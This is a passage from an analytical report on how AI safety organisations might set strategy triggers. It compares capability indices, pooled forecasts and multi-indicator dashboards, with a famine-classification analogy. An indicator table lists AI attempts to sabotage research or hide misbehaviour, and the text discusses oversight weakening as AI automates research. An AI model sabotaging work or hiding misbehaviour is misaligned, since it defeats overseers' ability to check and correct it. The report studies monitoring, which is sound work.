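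This simplicity has drawbacks. Every model has to take every test, the total cannot go above 100, and scores from different dates are comparable only if the tests and weights have stayed the same. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 64.9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives 65 as the leading score in November. The frontier barely moved in those five months if the tests were the same, but otherwise the two scores can't be used to measure progress. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each new test from the models that take it. Neither index counts speed or price, and O'Shei notes that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

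A narrower index can also help when the worry concerns one kind of harm. In April 2026 Anthropic considered the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that its release had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen such benchmarks using a modified form of the ECI method. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

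The sceptics' comparisons were partly flawed because some of the published results were for an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were too near saturation to show a large gap between the models. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap. The researchers could add these tests to the index without discarding the old results, so they could measure the jump against more than a year of earlier models. The general ECI leaves out many of these cybersecurity tests, and a strategist who watched only the general ECI could have missed the jump.

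Even a narrow index can be too broad for a particular decision. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known software flaw, and only one is explicitly about defence. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations recorded. The number rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws also surged in those months, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The seven-month figure therefore applies to writing attacks, and it remains unclear how far the model advanced in finding flaws to attack.

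Epoch AI also had to decide what counted as a perfect score on ExploitGym, one of the new tests, where the task is to use a flaw to run arbitrary code. The test's makers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI chose 65%. It reports that any ceiling of 50% or more would have led to much the same result.

### What an index offers a strategist

An index shows how far the frontier is from a chosen level and how fast it is approaching, whereas a milestone gives no reading until a model reaches it. An organisation can therefore convert the time it needs into index points. Suppose a funder wants safeguards in place when the ECI reaches 180 and needs nine months to build a team. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 10.5 points in nine months, so the funder should act at about 169 or 170. A developer that needs only three months could wait until about 176. Epoch AI's trend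 line reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for a new record model at that date. If progress speeds up, 10.5 points would cover less than nine months, and the funder would need to set its trigger lower.

Supporters also hope that a composite index would give early warning of a rapid acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues argue that a continuous scale could do this, and in their simulations they could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, though with many false alarms.

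An index can also measure how far apart developers are. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. OpenAI's models had set records of 156.2 in February and 158.6 in March, so Moonshot was four or five months behind, give or take about two months. Policymakers who rely on restricting access to the best models need to know how long the restriction will matter, and they cannot learn that from a milestone that only one company has reached. The index may understate the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them more heavily for benchmarks.

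Researchers can use the same scale to estimate how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls about sixfold a year. This matters to anyone who expects a dangerous ability to spread beyond the richest companies, but the estimate is rough because it depends on three families of Meta's Llama models, for which the results ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

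Proponents also argue that the index is inexpensive to produce and resists manipulation. The method reuses existing scores, so it needs neither new tests nor users to vote on answers. Training a model to excel on one benchmark raises its ECI score much less than its score on that benchmark. Companies can still publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

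None of this determines which index level should trigger a change in strategy, and the funder's choice of 180 was arbitrary. The usual remedy is to translate points into something familiar. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The formula also gives the expected score on any benchmark, so a reader can estimate how a model at 180 would score on FrontierMath.

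*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) goes further and places groups of people on the scale. It splits capability into four parts, including "fluid intelligence" and the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. It estimates that models had reached the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work by about the summer of 2026, while human experts still led in fluid intelligence and would lose that lead in 2027 or 2028 if the trend stayed linear. But four of the ten runs of the statistical program placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by a few months to years. A trigger set at "the level of a human expert" would be easier to understand than one set at 180, but its date would depend heavily on where experts were placed on the scale.

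## The case for combined forecasts

If an organisation cannot tell what an index score of 180 would mean for the world, it can ask people how likely a specific event is, such as AI replacing human AI researchers by the end of next year, and combine their answers into a forecast aggregate. A funder could decide to change strategy when the aggregate for that event reaches 25%, and its board could understand the rule without knowing about benchmarks.

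Forecasters can also use evidence other than benchmark scores. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. One method extends the trend in how much workers say AI speeds up their work, which gives mid-2028. Another extends the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI already does, which gives late 2027. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added company revenue as a guide.

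Combined forecasts could also prompt action earlier. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could no longer rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. A year earlier, when there was more time to hire and build, forecasters could have estimated the probability that such a model would appear. But they could have been wrong, and experts can't check a forecast about next year the way they can check a working break-in.

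### How separate forecasts become one number

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, publishes a "community prediction" for each question, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The site numbers the current forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. If there are 100 forecasts, the newest 13 carry slightly more than half the weight. When those 13 agree, their figure becomes the community prediction, regardless of the other 87. This lets the prediction respond quickly to news, but it also lets a few active users move it.

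Metaculus has also calculated a second aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushes the result away from 50%, a step called extremising. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Across all topics, the second aggregate was only slightly more accurate, scoring 0.122 compared with 0.127 for the community prediction, although the difference can be larger within a single subject such as AI.

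Manifold and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. Traders who stake more have more influence on the price. Manifold uses play money and Kalshi real money. Metaculus users instead earn a score designed to reward them for reporting what they really believe, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the platform is not a market.

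The AGI Timelines Dashboard, made by Goodheart Labs, shows questions about when AGI will arrive from all three platforms side by side and combines them into an aggregate forecast. On 23 May 2026, the aggregate median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043.

Anyone who combines forecasts has to choose a pooling rule, and the choice can determine whether a trigger fires. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 28% and the median is 20%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). The three odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197, its cube root is 0.27, and converting that to a probability gives 0.27/1.27, or 21%. A trigger set at 25% would fire only under the mean.

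The rules also react differently when one person takes an extreme view:

| Pooling rule | 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 5%, 20%, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 27% | 40% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 7% | 39% |

The median protects a trigger from one reckless or dishonest forecaster, but it also discards a warning from someone with good reason to be alarmed. With the geometric mean of odds, one person who is nearly certain that nothing will happen can keep the trigger from firing. If an organisation thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is the figure to compare with its threshold of C/(C + L). If each forecaster has different evidence, pooling the odds makes more sense, and there is a case for extremising too, because the combined evidence is stronger than any one person's.

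These differences matter for AI because forecasters disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Adding more forecasters does not always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished only 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

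### The milestone inside the forecast

A forecast aggregate is always a forecast of something, and that something is usually a milestone. One of the best-known AI questions on Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces its rules, under which one system must be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges question the system and try to tell it from a person;
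- answer Winograd schema questions, which turn on what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours' worth of play.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (May 2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four tests because it was the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail. The Atari game has turned out to be the last obstacle. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted the other three as met by February 2026: the Winograd questions by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5.

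Even that count is generous, because the rules require a "unified" system that could explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. Three models that each pass one test do not qualify. The training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hardly possible for a model trained on much of the internet.

A game that has little to do with any danger from AI can therefore decide the date. The question could stay open while AI automates research, because no developer has chosen to demonstrate a system playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. Or a developer could stage the demonstration next week, and the date would arrive without any change in the risk. An organisation that takes its trigger from this question needs to read the rules as carefully as those of any other milestone.

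### How forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is usually its most aggressive forecaster. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

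Lifland and colleagues went much further in their November update. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027. Their biggest single source was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They published the update in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

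The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The most systematic panel gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

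The experts gave even odds of AGI by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, so 2050 is not the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the two medians, a rough method, gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
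| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | November 2026 |
| Goodheart Labs dashboard | AGI, as each platform defines it | Median 2031 | May 2026 |
| Metaculus community | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | February 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

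The choice of forecasters can matter far more than the pooling rule. Suppose a trigger fires when AGI is expected within three years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in February 2024 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about three years. A trigger tied to his view would have fired then, while one tied to the expert panel's median of 2050 would fire in 2047 if the experts never changed their minds.

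### How accurate forecasters have been

The track record mostly covers short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted the end-of-2025 values of various measures. Most had some experience in AI, half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They resembled the people who might sit on an AI safety organisation's forecasting panel.

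| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
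| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts did well on most of the benchmarks and badly on revenue. Some forecasters gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year. More worryingly for anyone planning safeguards, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

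A single striking result can also move forecasts too far. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the eventual score. Forecasts made after the announcement were slightly too high. A trigger already close to its threshold could have fired because of that overreaction.

Knowing how accurately people forecast benchmarks is little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust. In the same survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's scores correctly and still be wrong about how much a high score matters.

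Over longer periods, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, to the gold-level performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. The median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues had given a 60% chance that AI would even help substantially to solve one by 2040.

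Experts can even be unaware of what AI has already done. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from a 2022 survey of AI researchers with the dates of various achievements. The respondents gave AI an even chance of grouping previously unknown objects into classes by 2025, but it had already done so in 2021.

Panels that forecast events too late will cause misses. An organisation could correct for this by lowering its threshold, but not every group errs in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. None of these records tests a forecast of AGI itself, so they are weak evidence for choosing between a panel that expects AGI in 2031 and one that expects it in 2050.

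### Where forecasts can mislead a trigger

Forecasters who agree may all be relying on the same evidence. Many people shortened their timelines within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, and someone watching several aggregates would have seen them move together. Yet much of that movement rested on one estimate. The 凤凰网 news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions. METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this a guess. If either figure is wrong, averaging the forecasts that relied on it will not remove the error. Forecasters can also copy one another across platforms, since a Kalshi trader can look up the Metaculus figure before placing a bet.

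Defenders can reply that people who share evidence still judge it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same METR report and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought many people were correcting forecasts they should have changed months before. Pooling can reduce errors of judgement like these, but not errors in the report itself. To limit the effect of errors in the report, an organisation can ask each forecaster what they would have said without it. If the trigger fires only because of the report, the organisation should check the report before changing strategy.

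Forecasters may also be predicting different events. Mowshowitz lists six things people mean by "timelines", from AI taking over AI research to everyone being dead.

Even a percentage can be ambiguous. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises a question that asked what share of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. An answer of 60% for slow progress could mean a 60% chance that every panelist will choose it, or near certainty that 60% of them will. It would therefore be a mistake to use this number in a trigger as the probability of slow progress.

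The remedy is to write a question about the exact event that the pivot is meant to prepare for. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and argues that AI forecasters, which now match top humans on traditional questions, are a cheaper alternative. An organisation could ask them its own question every week, but the question would still need a clear test of whether the event had happened.

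A harder problem arises when a forecast changes the outcome, because the response to it can make the forecast wrong. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 40% chance within three years if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they pause development. Governments have agreed to pause when a forecast exceeds 25%. If forecasters publish 40%, governments pause and the true chance drops to 10%. If forecasters foresee the pause and publish 10%, governments do nothing and the true chance is 40%.

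Existing forecasts may already account for government intervention. *Forecasting AGI* observes that on Manifold the cumulative probability of AGI rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. One explanation it offers is that a later arrival would leave time for an international pause. A reader of such a market can't tell how much of a low probability is due to expected technical difficulty and how much to expected intervention. If traders expect intervention, a government that relaxes because the probability is low removes one of the reasons it is low.

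Forecasters can avoid the circularity by assuming that nobody pivots. Lifland and colleagues do this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the example, the forecast then stays at 40% whether or not governments act on it. The problem is also small for a funder that moves a few grants, because its decision would hardly affect when AGI arrives.

But nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition fails. After a pause, forecasters who said 40% could not show they were right, and those who exaggerated to bring about the pause would face no penalty. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause in the same article as its forecast. That does not make the forecast insincere, but a government using such numbers would benefit from including forecasters who oppose a pause and giving more weight to people with good records on questions that did resolve.

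## The case for keeping several indicators separate

An index and a forecast aggregate both turn many pieces of evidence into one number. People who prefer a dashboard object that this hides which piece of evidence changed. Suppose an index averages a model's scores for hacking, biology and persuasion, and all three start at 40. The average reaches 50 if every score rises by 10 points, but also if hacking jumps to 70 and the other two stay at 40. The jump in hacking calls for an urgent review of computer security, but someone who sees only the average can't tell which of the two happened.

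A loss in one field can also cancel a gain in another. If a developer removes biology texts from its training data, its next model might score 12 points lower in biology and 12 points higher in hacking. The average would stay the same even though the model would be more useful for cyberattacks.

Publishers of indices can partly answer this objection by releasing the components, as Artificial Analysis does for its tests and Epoch AI does for mathematics and software engineering. But a trigger tied to the total still doesn't use the components separately.

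Sometimes one indicator is hard to interpret without another. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D). They would be especially worried if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while faults in AI-made work also increased. A weighted sum of the two measures could reach the same total if AI use rose very sharply and faults did not rise at all, so the total alone would not distinguish the two situations.

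### Judgement or a fixed rule

An organisation can use judgement to interpret a dashboard, much as the committee that dates US recessions weighs several economic series without a formula. Or it can set a threshold for each indicator and decide beforehand how many must cross theirs before it acts. It might act when any one indicator crosses its threshold, only when all of them do, or when at least k out of n do (a k-of-n rule).

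These rules lead to very different errors. Suppose each of three independent indicators wrongly crosses its threshold 10% of the time when there is no danger and fails to cross it 20% of the time when there is.

- **Any one.** The rule avoids a false alarm only if all three indicators stay quiet, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. It misses only if all three miss, which happens 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%.
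- **All three.** A false alarm needs three simultaneous errors, so the rate is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A single miss is enough to silence the rule, so it misses 1 − 0.8³ of the time, or 48.8%.
- **Two of three.** A false alarm needs at least two errors: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same calculation for misses is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

Requiring two of three indicators leads to fewer missed pivots and fewer needless ones than relying on a single indicator. Whether it is the best rule depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the danger is present one time in ten, and a missed pivot is nine times as bad as a needless one. Counting a needless pivot as 1, the expected loss per decision is 0.12 if two of three indicators are required, 0.25 if any one is enough, and 0.44 if all three are required. Acting on any one indicator becomes the best rule once a missed pivot is about 23 times as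 bad as a needless one.

Assuming independence is optimistic, since all three indicators may rely on the same company's data or respond to the same new model. Suppose the three share a single reading half the time, right or wrong, and are independent the other half. Each cell below gives the false alarm rate followed by the miss rate.

| Rule | Independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
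|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1%, 0.8% | 18.6%, 10.4% | 10%, 20% |
| Two of three | 2.8%, 10.4% | 6.4%, 15.2% | 10%, 20% |
| All three | 0.1%, 48.8% | 5.1%, 34.4% | 10%, 20% |

When indicators are correlated, every rule for combining them performs more like a single indicator. The any-one rule then gives fewer false alarms but far more misses. With half the readings shared, it misses thirteen times as often as with independent indicators. An organisation that chose the rule because it could not tolerate a miss would be much less safe than it thought.

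### How the rule for famine works

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a long-running example of a fixed rule with several indicators. UN agencies, governments and aid groups use it to grade hunger in five phases, of which the last is famine. FEWS NET (2024), a US-funded famine warning network, explains that an area is in famine when three things are true:

- at least 20% of the population faces an extreme lack of food;
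- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Famine is declared only when all three indicators reach their thresholds, so one faulty survey cannot produce a declaration. The separate indicators are also useful when famine has not been declared. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that households can be in "Catastrophe", the household equivalent of famine, even if the area as a whole is not in famine. This happens when they make up less than 20% of the population, or when malnutrition or deaths have not reached the threshold. Aid workers can therefore see how many people are starving without waiting for the area to be classified.

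War often prevents anyone from collecting all three kinds of data. The 2019 edition of the IPC manual added fuller rules for places that aid workers can barely reach. Analysts can classify an area as "Famine Likely" if the available evidence points to famine but is too limited for a full classification. The IPC has since described a similar category, famine with "reasonable evidence", which relaxes the requirement for clear evidence on all three thresholds. Analysts need clear evidence that two have been passed and a reasonable judgement that the third probably has been too. In August 2025 the IPC used this category for Gaza Governorate, which lacked reliable death counts.

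Critics object that famine declarations come too late. The three indicators usually worsen in order: people run out of food, then children become malnourished, then deaths rise. A rule that requires all three is met only when the slowest indicator, deaths, crosses its threshold. In a district of 100,000 people, the mortality threshold is 20 deaths a day. If a survey measures that rate over the previous 90 days, 1,800 people have died by the time analysts have the result.

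The delay can be deadly, as it was in Somalia in 2011. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. Roughly half occurred before the declaration of famine in July 2011.

Sudan provides more recent evidence. In February 2024 Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that a child was dying every two hours in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur. The committee that reviews famine findings for the IPC did not confirm famine there until August. In October 2026 the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in other parts of the country. IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reports that by then child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, and child death rates in the surveyed camps had reached emergency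 levels.

The IPC's defenders reply that famine was never meant to be the signal to start helping. A chart by the UN's World Food Programme labels Phase 4, the phase before famine, "the final warning for action". The IPC also issues warnings before it classifies anything as famine. In a September alert, *SOMALIA* (2026), its analysts called for urgent action because of a risk of famine.

This is a good defence of the classification, but donors have not always used it as intended. *A Dangerous Delay* (2012), by Oxfam and Save the Children, recounts that forecasters warned of the crisis in the Horn of Africa from August 2010, yet the full international response began only after famine was declared eleven months later. For many donors, the declaration was in effect the trigger.

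An AI organisation could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how to respond at each stage. It might increase monitoring when one indicator crosses its threshold, start hiring for short-term safeguards when two do, and ask for a halt to a training run when all three do. It should also avoid making an early response depend on a late indicator. A rule that waited for AI companies to dismiss their research staff would trigger too late, much like one that waited for deaths.

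### Indicators of AI doing AI research

The most developed proposals for dashboards in AI concern the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress and leave people less able to check it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and divides the possible indicators into three groups.

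The first group consists of general abilities that models still lacked, such as completing very long tasks, following vague instructions and learning new skills on the job. The second consists of benchmarks for AI research, ordered from software engineering to running experiments, generating ideas and setting a research strategy. Both groups can give early warning, because a model must be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. But the researchers knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy, and models might show little progress on either until shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how quickly models advance from one kind of work to the next.

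The third group is evidence from inside companies. It reflects real work rather than tests, but it tends to arrive late, and companies may treat it as a trade secret. Toner and colleagues would look, for instance, at how companies divide spending between staff and computing power, and how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones.

Chan and colleagues go into more detail, with 14 metrics drawn from experiments, staff surveys and company records. They recommend reading these in combination because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. The two proposals overlap, and their indicators differ a great deal in who could observe them:

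| Indicator | What a change could show | Who could observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI could do more of the work | Anyone with access to the model | Real research is messier than the tests |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | People add little, if AI alone does as well as a mixed team | Outside researchers, at considerable cost | Results depend on the tasks and on the people's skill |
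| Staff surveys | Researchers think AI makes them faster | The company, or an assessor it admits | People misjudge their own productivity |
| How researchers spend their time | People are doing less research, or less checking | The company | Time-tracking software intrudes on privacy |
| Faults in AI-made work, by level of review | Checking is falling behind | The company | Some faults come to light long afterwards |
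| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The work needs closer supervision | The company | Undetected attempts do not count |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Research is advancing faster | The company, with estimates by outsiders | It does not show whether AI caused the change |
| Number of research staff | AI is replacing people | Outsiders, partly from public sources | A company can sideline people long before it dismisses them |

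The most informative indicators of human control are mostly visible only to the AI companies themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use new systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders noticing. They want governments to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to officials and independent auditors. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic are co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to report.

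*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests building such a monitoring system now, so that its results could be shared securely with regulators if countries later agree to coordinate. It would cover the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete, companies' results against their own risk thresholds, and the use of agents in work that matters for safety. Epoch AI proposes a common list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US database of occupations. Companies could then report in the same terms where AI helps and where it doesn't, so readers could compare their reports.

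Figures that companies already publish show why someone might keep the indicators separate. Anthropic has reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to The Decoder, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the real gain in productivity was unclear. METR's central estimate was that the speed of progress at Anthropic had slightly less than doubled. An index that gave much weight to code output would have risen far more than the speed of progress did. Viewed separately, the figures suggest that AI was writing most of the code well before it was doing most of the research.

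### The reader's freedom to choose

If a dashboard has no rule for interpreting its indicators, readers can choose their own conclusion. Toner and colleagues saw how this can happen among experts at the workshop, where some expected rapid automation, others expected progress to level off, and each group could explain away evidence against its view. For example, if a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a basic limit on its intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer and expects a quick fix. The researchers warn that new data may not settle such disagreements.

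More indicators give the reader more freedom to choose which ones to believe. If 14 independent indicators had the error rates used above, there would be a 77% chance of at least one false alarm when there was no danger, and a 96% chance of at least one false reassurance when there was. Real indicators overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a reader who can decide which ones matter after seeing the results will usually find one to support either view.

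Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence to judge how much AI has sped up its research, and outside reviewers have interpreted that evidence differently. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was of little use for judging the overall risk because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

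Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

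Outsiders cannot easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors advance. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore let more people join the debate but might not settle it.

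A fixed rule would leave less to argue about, but companies have been slow to adopt one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but that neither has proposed values at which those measures would trigger limits. The paper suggests a rule based on whether people still understand the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it without AI assistance. If they could not explain it well enough, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release models. The auditor would still have to judge whether an explanation was good enough,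 but the consequences of failing would be set in advance.

Fixed rules have critics too. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. He also expects a developer to act on a model that is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, which is the kind of judgement that defenders of discretion want to keep.

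An organisation can keep some of that judgement if the rule determines when it must deliberate but leaves the response open. For example, the rule could require the board to meet within a month of two of three indicators crossing their thresholds, and to publish its reasons if it decides not to pivot. The board could still make a bad decision, but it could not skip the question unnoticed.

A two-of-three rule works better if the readings come from different sources. If one company supplies all three, a single decision about what to count or disclose can move them all, and the rule loses much of its advantage over one indicator. A funder might therefore use a company's own figures on faults in AI-made work, benchmark scores from an outside tester, and an independent estimate of how many researchers the company employs.

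## Whether combining measures makes a trigger more reliable

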